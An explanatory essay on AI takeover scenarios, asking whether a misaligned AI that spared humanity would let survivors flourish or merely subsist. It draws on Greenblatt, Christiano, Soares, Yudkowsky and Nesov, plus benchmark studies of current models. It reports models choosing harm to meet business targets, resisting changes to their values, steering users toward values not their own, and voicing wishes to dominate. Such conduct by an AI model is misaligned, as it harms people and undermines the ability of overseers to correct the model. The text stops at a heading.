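# Would a misaligned AI that spared humans let them live well or only keep them alive?

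## What it takes to keep people alive and what it takes for them to live well

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power without human consent. Most discussion of it concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose aims differ seriously from what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says misalignment can arise when developers reward a rough stand-in for their actual goal, or when a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Seizing power would take much more than such an error, including the ability to evade oversight, follow long plans and defeat attempts to regain control. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

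AI systems could take over without causing human extinction. In *I'm often asked*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes dying from having a bad future, and thinks there is a good chance of bad futures in which AI systems take over but do not kill everyone. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), if humans can never regain control, the likely outcomes are irreversible and range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. A custodian AI is an AI, or group of AIs, that holds all power and keeps some humans alive.

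The usual reason for expecting a misaligned AI to spare humans is that keeping them alive would take almost none of a very powerful AI's resources, so it might do so out of a slight wish to spare them, or in exchange for something from another party that wanted them alive. Even Nate Soares, who expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone, accepts part of this. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he points out that horses survived after they stopped being economically useful because some people like having them around, and he grants that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would not kill them. He doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

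### How many might survive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AI takes over, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. The 50% is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, rather than a forecast that half the population dies.

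Greenblatt attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk from an AI takeover to industrial expansion, in which AIs build so much and so fast that people can no longer live on Earth. He adds about 5 points for killing during the takeover and about 4 for AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected death toll across all takeovers to about half of humanity. He describes his work as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and every input is a guess. Still, his estimates imply that most takeovers would leave survivors, possibly billions.

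John Clark Levin, who also writes on advanced AI, objected in 2026 that few outcomes would fall in the middle of this range, and he expects either few deaths or almost total death. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to kill the survivors. Armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to protect people well until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority fall in between.

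Levin's estimates cover superintelligent AI whether or not it takes over. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humans either go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He says these figures imply an expected death toll of about 89% of people if AI does take over.

The airliner comparison is loose, as Levin admits. The speed and angle of a crash determine how many people die, whereas an AI could stop killing whenever it chose. His argument about resistance is harder to dismiss, though it is weaker if the AI could take power before anyone could organise. How he classifies the outcomes matters more for the lives of survivors. He puts extinction and a human zoo in the same category, while Greenblatt's figures count the people in the zoo as alive.

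### What counts as surviving

"Humans survive" covers at least five states of the world:

- Stored records: the AI keeps brain scans, genetic data or cultural archives, and no living people, with the option of rebuilding humans later.
- Emulations: the AI scans people's brains and runs them as software, so that minds (often called uploads) go on without bodies.
- A shelter: a few people live in a sealed habitat while the AI boils the oceans or strips the biosphere outside.
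- A managed reserve: a population lives on a territory whose borders, numbers and rules the AI sets.
- An intact Earth: the AI's industry leaves the planet's climate and ecosystems in working order, and people go on living across it.

The list runs roughly from the options that would take the AI the fewest resources to those that would take the most. It also runs from states that many people would call death to one that nobody would. Greenblatt counts an upload as alive if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, and as dead otherwise. He also counts people as dead if an AI has turned them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. Someone with a looser definition of being alive would count fewer deaths in the same future.

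Humanity could in some sense survive through stored records even if everyone now living died. In the discussion beneath *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay by Vladimir Nesov, one participant suggested that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) unwilling to devote many resources to humans could skip even uploading them. It could restart humanity at a convenient date from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs at first playing the parts of a human society for the new people to grow up in. Another participant, considering whether future technology could restore a frozen brain, thought the result would be more like a twin brother than himself.

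Payment by outsiders might not do much to help humans live well either. A reader replying to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that aliens interested in humans might prefer a pristine copy in stasis to a living population that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions.

Even if people survive on a living planet, their physical surroundings do not determine how they live. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In three of them, people survive in the care of a supremely powerful AI, but their lives differ. Under the "Zookeeper", people feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Under the "Benevolent Dictator", everyone knows that the AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. The "Protector God" hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways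 that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny.

### Subsistence and flourishing

Subsistence means having only the food, shelter, safety and health care needed to stay alive. Flourishing means living well by one's own standards. A custodian AI could meet all of people's subsistence needs without letting them flourish at all.

The philosopher Adam Bales comes close to this distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where he separates three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. An AI that ran the galaxy and left a valley of farmers alone would have disenfranchised them without incapacitating them. But Bales's incapacitation covers food and shelter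 as well as social ties and a meaningful life. A custodian AI could easily provide the first two without the others, because any AI with a reason to keep humans alive has a reason to feed them but may have no reason to let them live among other people.

If flourishing is defined by a person's own standards, an AI could meet the definition by manipulating people into lowering their standards. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into agency, the freedom and ability to act on one's choices, and authenticity, which means that one's values are one's own and not the product of manipulation. A definition of flourishing must count only standards that are authentic in this sense.

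A working test of flourishing is whether five goods are available to people who want them: community, freedom of movement, meaningful activity, reproduction and privacy. The test is availability because some people willingly give up each of these goods, as hermits give up community and monks give up having children. The five goods are not a theory of the good life.

Community means knowing other people over years, people who have their own lives and who need a person as well as help her. Someone without it might talk with software all day and still have nobody who would be worse off without her. A dozen people in a shelter would give her some company, but little choice of friends and even less choice of partners.

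Freedom of movement is mostly the ability to leave. Without it, a healthy, well-fed person cannot get away from a neighbour she hates, or go and see whether the AI is telling her the truth about the outside world. This freedom comes in degrees, and nobody today has it without limit.

Meaningful activity has a result that matters to the person or to someone else, and it can go wrong. Without it, people have only pastimes in which nothing is at stake. Meaningful activity may be the hardest of the five for even a generous AI to provide, because the AI could do every job better itself. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* touches on this difficulty, saying that an AI that looked after humans as well as possible would have to leave some of their problems unsolved so that they still had challenges of their own.

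Reproduction is the freedom to have and raise children, or not to. A person without it might live a long, healthy life in the last generation. Or she might learn that the AI has grown children from her cells and raised them somewhere else. Sterilisation and forced breeding both take this freedom away.

Privacy means that some part of life goes unwatched. Without it, a person can never try out an opinion, a friendship or a plan before the AI knows about it, and this is a loss even if the AI does nothing with what it sees. Bales notes a parallel view about domination, on which having the ability to control someone counts as dominating them, even if that ability is never used. If an AI had watched everything for thirty years without intervening, people would still wonder what would make it intervene.

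A hypothetical woman of fifty lives alone in clean, warm rooms that she cannot leave. Her meals suit her exactly, a scan each morning catches disease before she feels it, and she can expect to reach 120. The only voice she hears is the AI's. She spends her days on puzzles that the AI wrote and already has the answers to, and it deletes them at night. It stores her eggs and will decide what happens to them. Sensors cover every room, including the bathroom. She has everything that subsistence includes and none of the five goods. By Greenblatt's definitions she is a survivor, since nothing has killed her, altered her mind or uploaded her against her will, though he allows in a footnote for fates other than death that are as bad or worse.

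Power is not among the five. People are disempowered when they cannot affect the decisions that govern their lives, however well off they are otherwise. Humans under a custodian AI would be disempowered, or nearly so, because the AI could overrule them at any time. People disagree about whether this alone spoils a life. Nesov thinks permanent disempowerment is a likely future for humanity, but that it would not limit any quality of life that fairly modest resources can support.

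*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) compares disempowerment to ordinary economic life, in which most people already have almost no influence. If one worker turns down a job, someone similar takes it. One customer's purchases do not change the price. Booms and busts arrive without explanation and can put people out of work. The comparison has some merit, since plenty of people with no influence over the economy have friends, children and work they care about. But a worker today can also change employers, move to another city or help vote out a government. Firms that ignore her individually still need workers and customers as a group, while a custodian AI might not need anyone.

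Writers take three views on whether such an AI would provide the five goods as well as food. One view, roughly Nesov's, is that an AI that cared enough to spare humans would also care enough to let them live well, since this would take few of its resources. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's concern would probably be of the wrong kind, a slightly human-like preference that does not give people even a slightly nice future. Others argue from self-interest rather than concern that an AI with something to gain or fear from humans might do better by treating them tolerably than by using force.

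## The case that an AI willing to spare humans would let them live well

The hopeful view combines two claims. The first is that an AI that learned from human writing would probably pick up at least a little concern for people. The second is that a little would be enough, because giving everyone a good life would take so few of a superintelligence's resources. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) makes the second claim in a short note, arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI would likely need only negligible resources to keep humans happy or well. Christiano has argued for the first claim at more length.

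### A trace of concern

Christiano starts from how people treat creatures that have no power over them. Most people care a little whether a cow gets what it wants, which is different from enjoying the sight of cows in a field. He calls this kindness, by which he means only a willingness to help existing weak agents get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on such help. He thinks humanity's share is well above a millionth, though cows get only a small part of it.

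Anyone confident that a misaligned AI would kill people out of indifference must expect it to devote a far smaller share of its resources to kindness, perhaps less than a trillionth. That would make it a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Christiano sees little reason for such confidence. A mind with many jumbled preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and a preference that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources handicaps it so slightly that neither evolution nor training is likely to remove it. AIs also have sources of kindness that evolution never gave humans. They learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and training rewards them for treating people well.

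Any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species itself was like. So humans don't single out kindness only because they happen to have it, as a sceptic might object. Christiano accepts that this would be a good objection to predicting that AIs will like art.

One species is still a very small sample. It is evidence against near-certainty that AIs will have no kindness at all, but much weaker evidence about whether they will probably have some. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%. He also grants that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would lose it.

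### Why an AI with no use for people might govern them well

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov says that farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something valuable from them, and he thinks the same was true of conquered peoples and lower classes. He argues that a technologically mature superintelligence could do everything better without humans, so it would have no reason to put them in bad conditions for their labour or their bodies.

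Suppose the AI has set aside some matter and energy for humans. As a superintelligence, it would have few of the failings, such as ignorance, corruption and bad medicine, that can lead a human government to serve its people badly on a fixed budget. Nesov expects the machinery needed to govern well to take up only a fraction of what the AI had already set aside. An AI that had decided to keep humans would therefore have no reason to govern them badly.

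An AI that spared humans would not have to dictate how they live. Nesov compares its role to that of physics, which governs every atom in a human body without coercing anyone's will. An AI could aim to avoid coercion as easily as it could pursue any other goal. If AIs also learned to keep their values from drifting, even a slight regard for humans could last indefinitely.

People would still lose a great deal. Nesov counts about 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and almost all of them would go to the AIs. Humans would have too little matter for any of them to grow into a mind equal to the strongest AIs. Their small share would also limit how long they and their civilisation could last in the very distant future, when usable energy runs short everywhere. But few people now alive would notice these losses on an ordinary day.

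The argument rules out one motive for mistreatment, but not neglect. People can destroy a species' habitat without having any use for the species. Nesov recognises this, and makes the case depend on the AI having about as much regard for humans as humans would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if saving it were completely safe and took almost no resources. One reader doubted that even this would be enough. The reader argued that sparing Earth some sunlight might be as small a sacrifice for an AI as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, yet billionaires do not give everyone a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that many worthy causes go unfunded because there are too many to fund them all, whereas humanity as a whole is a single conspicuous case that would take few resources to save.

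There seems to be a wide range in how much an AI could value humans and still keep them alive without sharing power with them. Another reader called this arrangement fragile, because humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and share power if it valued them slightly more. But if preserving Earth takes less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, as Greenblatt thinks, an AI that gave humans a billionth and one that gave them a thousandth would both keep them alive without giving them any real power, though the second would give them a million times as much.

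### How strong the motive might be

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether its own or supplied by outsiders. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70%.

The AI's willingness to spare humans could fail to be enough if it cared more about avoiding a month's delay to its industry than about everyone's lives, or if several AIs were racing each other. The AI might also never get around to acting on that willingness. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out small wishes that take few resources but have nothing to do with their main work, and he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that a very capable AI would be the same.

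Greenblatt puts the chance of a large motive to spare people, one with a weight above a thousandth, at about 30%. A motive that large would override most of the reasons a small one might fail. If keeping people alive were among the AI's main aims, it could also change how the AI took power. A slight wish to spare people would hardly ever outweigh even a small gain in the odds of winning, so an AI with only that wish might kill billions on the way and look after the rest. Greenblatt thinks a very small motive might secure survivors only a shelter or an upload.

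A reader of the notes put the chance that the AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would do so because of its own preferences at only about 1%. The reader argued that making an AI care about humans in a way that still worked once it was superintelligent would require alignment research to go very well, in which case there would have been no takeover.

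The answer depends heavily on how the AI became misaligned. If training left it with goals unrelated to anything its developers rewarded, the reader's 1% seems reasonable. But the agent that ran to the coin's old position had learned something close to what its trainers wanted. An AI that failed in a similar way could end up with a distorted version of the concern for humans its developers tried to teach it. Nobody knows which kind of failure is more likely in a system able to take over, so both estimates are guesses.

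### What experiments on current models show

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted scores that predicted each model's choices. The scores fitted larger models' choices better, which suggests that those models had more coherent preferences. Some of these preferences were unattractive. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But larger models tended to be more strongly averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though some capable models were not. Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their values, which would help to preserve their concern for humans, or their lack of it.

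*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller version with 50 outcomes and five models, and varied the task the model was doing when it made the choice, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking hardly changed between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings of human lives and of the AI's self-preservation were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them when no task was specified.

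Choosing from a list takes a model no effort, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work better for outcomes they had ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in some country, if their entry won. Blind judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Work done for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause. The models seem to have acted on their aversion to harm but not on their ranking of good outcomes.

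*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will sacrifice a business goal to avoid harming people. In 1,428 scenarios, a model managing a business chose between an option that met its target but hurt people and a safe option that missed the target. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe option 7% of the time, GPT-4o 44% and Claude Sonnet 4 96%. When asked directly, the models judged harm much as people did, so the low scorers had recognised the harm and chosen it anyway. When the harmful option damaged only cheap objects such as furniture, Claude Sonnet 4 still met its target just 13% of the time, which suggests that much of its restraint was general caution rather than concern for people.

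The low scores may also be less damaging, at least to Christiano's argument. Every model became more cautious when the harmful option affected a larger share of people, so even the models most willing to do harm gave some weight to human harm. The scenarios also offered the model a gain of 10% or 50% for doing harm, while a custodian AI would give up closer to a billionth by letting humans live well.

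An AI that cares about people's health may not care about their freedom. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that support a person's control over her own life, such as leaving major decisions to her, with 3,000 tests per model. Average scores for the six ranged from 24% to 42% and did not rise consistently as models became more capable. Although Anthropic's models did best overall, they did worst, at 25%, on respecting a user's odd but harmless values. They tended to steer the user toward conventional benefits instead. A custodian AI with this habit might keep people healthy while slowly talking them out of their way of life.

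More recent models show a similarly mixed record. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored ten frontier models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations that tested for a desirable behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for a harmful one.

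Some of the concern that AI models appear to show for people may really be a preference for approval. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then had them answer it. The models favoured questions where they could be very helpful and questions from people who sounded distressed. They avoided questions that risked harm, and more strongly avoided those whose honest answer would be unwelcome. On a scale like chess ratings, an unwelcome honest answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points, enough on its own for the question to lose about six choices in seven, while a high risk of harm lowered it by 120. People living under an AI with these preferences could expect sympathy, but perhaps not the truth about their situation.

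Christiano's argument is about care for weak agents in general. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put models in the stronger position, as researchers with other AI models as their subjects. Claude took steps to protect the subjects 56% of the time, GPT 36% and Kimi 20%, while Gemini showed essentially no regard for their welfare. Not all of this was care. When asked to train a model to report positive welfare, Claude built an honest alternative 94% of the time, but often on the grounds that the original experiment would not be valid.

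This evidence supports the claim that a trace of concern is plausible in systems like today's. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that could take over, which would have gone through far more training and possibly many rounds of redesign by other AIs. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's preferences shift with the character it is playing, and that no clear set of preferences underlies all the characters. Further training can also reverse the preferences a model expresses. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that training had made misaligned gave answers such as "To dominate and control" when asked what they would do with total agency. An AI that had seized power might resemble these models more than the well-behaved ones.

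### From sparing people to letting them live well

An AI could want people alive without wanting anything else for them. The reader who gave low odds of caring illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose an AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 unit, whatever humans would do with a star as a gain of 10, and its own use of the star as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be a loss of 8 billion units, so the AI would slow its expansion to avoid that. It would never give humans a star, and would use only the resources needed to keep them alive and, the reader thought, plausibly happy. But the AI in this example gains nothing from making people happy, so it would be just as satisfied with the woman of fifty alone in her clean, warm rooms.

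Nesov's point about good administration does not show that spared humans would live well, because a skilled administrator is only good at what it is trying to do. A superintelligence that wanted only for humans to survive would use its skill to keep them alive. The kind of concern Christiano describes would serve people better, because it is directed at what they want, and most people want friends, privacy and the freedom to leave. He expects a kind AI to notice when people hate its help and try something else, though Soares doubts that an AI's concern would take such a convenient form.

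People could live well even if the AI did not care whether they did. On an intact Earth, people provide most of the five goods for each other. They make their own friends, raise their own children and close their own curtains. An AI that was unwilling to kill them and otherwise ignored them could leave them with lives much like today's, provided that it did not see them as a threat. In a sealed shelter, an AI's wish to spare people might be far from enough for them to live well, because it would control the doors, the sensors and the number of places, and people would have each of the five goods only if it allowed them.

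### Whether competition would wear the concern away

If many AIs compete for resources, those that use none on humans may grow faster and build more successors like themselves. After enough generations, the most common values would be those that had helped AIs compete, and faint concern for humans might not be among them.

How quickly competition eliminated this generosity would depend on the kind of cost it imposed. Suppose one AI gives humans a steady millionth of its income and therefore grows a millionth more slowly than its rival. After a hundred doublings, when both are about 10^30 times their original size, it would be less than 0.01% smaller than its rival. Selection that weak would hardly matter, as Christiano's argument assumes.

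An AI could lose much more from a delay at the start. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, which is trivial for an AI without rivals. But if industry doubled every month, an AI that waited a month while its competitors went ahead would end up half their size and stay behind as long as they all grew at the same rate. Sparing Earth could easily cause this kind of delay, because the AIs' industry would begin there, among the people.

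Rivals could avoid the problem by agreeing to leave Earth alone, since none would then fall behind. AIs capable of taking over the world might well be good at making such agreements, but they would have to reach one early, while some of them still cared about humans. An AI with a big enough lead over its rivals could leave Earth alone without an agreement.

A patient AI without such a lead could postpone most of its aims until the race was over. It could not postpone keeping people alive, but it could scan their brains, let their bodies die and return to the scans when it had resources to spare. An AI that cared only faintly about humans might still do this under competition, but the people it scanned would have no lives until it returned to them.

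## The case that an AI's concern for humans would be of the wrong kind

A trace of concern for humans could survive both training and competition and still do people little good, if it were concern for the wrong thing. Soares made this objection to Christiano in the comments on his own essay, *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. He thought Christiano's word "kindness" had too many connotations, so he called the trait pseudokindness, meaning an AI's wish to satisfy the preferences of existing weaker agents, in some sense of "satisfy". He accepts that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on this in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are many other ways to satisfy people's preferences, few of which would let people live well.

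### What it means to satisfy a preference

An AI that was neither stupid nor malicious might grant each person whatever she asked for, within some budget of matter and energy. Soares describes this as giving people power before wisdom, and he expects only the most careful and conscientious to come out of it alive and well. He points out that plenty of teenagers hold philosophies they will later drop, and that a teenager with enough power could commit to one permanently.

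Soares asks whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby age. A baby wants milk, warmth and company, and has no wish to grow up. Almost any parent would be horrified at keeping it a baby for ever, but the parent is thinking of what the child will come to want, or of what is good for children, not of what the baby wants now.

Adults have several sets of preferences that can conflict. Suppose a man says he wants to stop gambling but goes to the casino every night. An AI that served his stated preferences would keep him out. If it served his revealed preferences, the ones his choices suggest, it might build him a casino next door. His extrapolated preferences are what he would want if he were wiser, knew more and were more the person he wished to be, and they might differ from both. Yudkowsky calls this ideal, applied to humanity, coherent extrapolated volition.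 Soares thinks that people should want an AI to serve something like it, that most don't yet realise this, and that cruder ways of fulfilling their preferences could leave them "unrecognizable and broken". A superintelligence could work out what the gambler would want on reflection, but Soares worries that it would have no particular reason to care about those preferences more than the other two sets.

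The AI might also prefer improving people to satisfying their preferences. Soares says he might pay $5 to have every fish's preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would also teach it the meaning of friendship before fulfilling its wishes. If he is right, humans are not pseudokind in Christiano's sense, and Christiano loses his only observed example of a kind species.

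The fish example also shows a gap in the argument that a very faint preference would be enough. A preference competes with similar preferences as well as with the AI's main aims. If satisfying people as they are and turning them into something the AI likes better would each take a billionth of its resources, the AI will do the second, however small that share is.

### How far Christiano and Soares came to agree

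Christiano replied that ordinary helpers stop when those they are helping object. He thought some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, might press on, but that most people would ask first. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. Its members can talk, and their preferences are about as consistent as those of humans. One member hopes that the humans, who gain nothing from murder and seem to care slightly about them, will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how their society should look and will impose a change about as bad as being murdered. Christiano found the second member's prediction much less believable.

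Soares answered that people might never object. Because their preferences are not very consistent, they could endorse every step toward an outcome they would have rejected at the start. A lonely man might accept an AI companion, then ask for one that argues less, then stop answering his brother's calls because the companion is better company. Ten years later he has no community, though he never told the AI to stop.

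Current chatbots may do something like this on a small scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a conversation as disempowering when it moves a user toward false beliefs or toward values that are not authentically their own. In one example, the user comes under unconscious pressure to adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. The user could leave that conversation satisfied, so a helper that only watched for complaints would miss the problem.

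Gradual change is not ruinous in itself. Few people at fifty are who they would have chosen to be at twenty, and many are glad of it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem was so deep, arguing that anyone who really cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien would want to revise them. Christiano made a similar point, saying that attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve ideas such as autonomy and self-determination. He argued that a helper can avoid killing people without a full theory of what they would want on reflection. That seems right about killing, but it is less reassuring about the man with the AI companion, because the AI could claim to have respected his autonomy throughout.

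Soares at first guessed that people would mostly just end up dead, though he was unsure whether to put this above 90%. The exchange led him to take more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported giving this at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, but he did not settle on a figure. He also suggested that the AI might confine humans within some bounds and let them wreck their civilisation there, with more power than they knew how to use.

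A reader asked Christiano why an AI with a trace of human kindness would not also have a trace of human spite or enjoyment of arbitrary power, and said he might prefer death to the resulting mixture. Christiano replied that he was disputing only the claim that AIs would be indifferent. He conceded it was "totally plausible" that an AI would care about what happened to humans in a way that conflicted with humans' own preferences. The two men still disagreed about how many people would die, but neither claimed that the survivors would live well.

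### A conservationist with its own tastes

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the hope that AIs would preserve humans as humans preserve nature. They mainly expect an AI's desires to be too strange to include such a drive, but they also argue that the drive would not help much if it did appear, because the human version is so selective. People campaign for pandas while unappealing species such as the giant earwig die out largely unnoticed, and many people would gladly be rid of malarial mosquitoes.

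People might alter even the species they chose to keep. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, with good enough technology, humans might change such parasites so that they anaesthetise their hosts or lay their eggs in plants instead. An AI might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find the screwworm's habits, and breed new humans who feel no loneliness or have no music.

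The comparison with the screwworm is weaker than it looks. People object to the screwworm because of the harm it does to sheep. Music and most loneliness do no comparable harm to others, so the AI would need some other reason to remove them, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what it would be. Unlike screwworms, people can also ask to be left alone. The argument therefore works well against an AI that values humanity as a spectacle, a kind of concern Christiano never counted as kindness, but less well against one that gives weight to what people say they want.

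Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to the second kind in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* on whether AIs would care a little. Suppose that an AI has millions of preferences and one of them, with a billionth of its resources behind it, is for "free people getting what they want". They doubt that it would stay separate from the others, and they give examples of what it might become:

- The AI grants any wish at all, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
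- It separates people so that they can't kill each other and gives each of them a limited supply of wishes, with which most of them ruin their minds or lives.
- It makes a small habitable world where people satisfy their spite and vengeance as fully as their love.
- It governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people outgrow them.
- It lets people change, but steers the changes toward what it likes.
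- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous.

They offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be odder. Their point is that an AI with all human values at a low weight might well give humans a small, pleasant corner of the universe, but an AI with only some human-like values could get nearly everything right and still go badly wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a superintelligence with every human value except the desire for novelty repeats the same best day for ever.

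An AI could learn many wrong meanings of "help", but that doesn't show that it probably would. An AI trained on human writing doesn't pick a meaning at random. In that writing, helping a baby includes letting it grow up, and a model that learned its concern there might learn the ordinary meaning too. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires that training shape what an AI wants much less faithfully than what it understands. Tests of current models by Simhi and colleagues give this some support, since the models that chose profitable harm had recognised the harm. But this is far from showing that an AI would keep babies from ageing.

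An AI's developers would not have to specify each human value separately, either. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI could in principle have a single goal that referred to humans and to whatever those humans were trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. Such an AI would not need separate motives for friendship, privacy and so on. They think present training methods are far too crude to produce this goal reliably. But if a single goal could be enough, the target looks less narrow than the list of failures suggests.

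Even an AI that began with the ordinary meaning of kindness might not keep it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that the idea of respecting existing agents' preferences would break down as an AI thought harder about it. He compared this to a pre-modern person being shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Future people do nothing for the gods because they no longer find "gods" a useful description of anything, not because they have become callous. An AI might likewise stop finding "what humans want" a useful description. Another participant replied that an agent with any kindness would avoid reflection that it could foresee ending in horror. Habryka answered that the result would horrify humans but not the AI.

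The comparison with gods is weaker than Habryka suggests. People stopped making offerings to gods largely because they concluded that gods didn't exist, and an AI could easily confirm that humans exist. His worry about reflection is more serious where preferences are vague. An AI that looked closely at what the gambler wants might find no single preference to respect, and would then have to decide by its own standard.

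### Which goods depend on the exact form of concern

A crude form of concern would damage some of the five goods more than others. Community is fairly robust, because people who live near each other make their own friends. To take community away, an AI would have to separate people or give them substitutes they liked better. Separation is one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, and an AI could end up providing such substitutes by honestly serving people's revealed preferences.

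Pseudokindness concerns agents that already exist, so an AI could care for every living human without wanting there to be any more. Soares described a lucky outcome as a small, limited and "ultimately-childless" future. For people to keep having children, the AI would have to count their wish for children among the preferences worth satisfying, and it could easily leave that wish out because granting it would create more people to care for.

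People's freedom of movement would depend on how the AI treated risk. If a woman wanted to sail alone across an ocean, an AI that granted people's wishes would let her, but one that cared mainly about her safety would keep her ashore, and it could regard this as concern for her.

An AI would need more precision to preserve meaningful activity. If the same woman says she wants a boat, she may want to own one, or she may want to spend two winters building one and find out whether it floats. If she wants to build it, an AI that delivers a finished boat the next morning has done what she said but taken away the activity she wanted. To avoid this, the AI must know when to withhold help, which takes more subtlety than giving it.

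Close attention of any kind conflicts with privacy. An AI can't serve preferences it doesn't know, and if it infers them from people's choices, it has to watch those choices. An AI that cared only whether the species survived would need little more than a rough count of the population. The more carefully an AI tried to give people what they wanted, the more closely it would have to watch them, unless it also gave real weight to their wish not to be watched.

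A more attentive AI would not always be better to live under. In several of the worst cases, the AI is eager to help but has a slightly wrong idea of what help is. An AI that mostly neglected people could do less harm to all five goods, as long as people could feed and protect themselves.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes another way for an AI to avoid neglecting people without having to read their minds. The AI would protect people's power to pursue a wide range of possible goals, and share that power fairly among them, so it would not need to know which goals anyone actually has. An AI with this aim would have no reason to keep the woman ashore or to study her every choice. It might protect friendship less reliably, since someone can have many options and nobody to talk to. The proposal is also meant for developers who can choose their AI's aims, and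 a misaligned AI would have this aim only by luck.

### Whether leaving people alone is a simpler target

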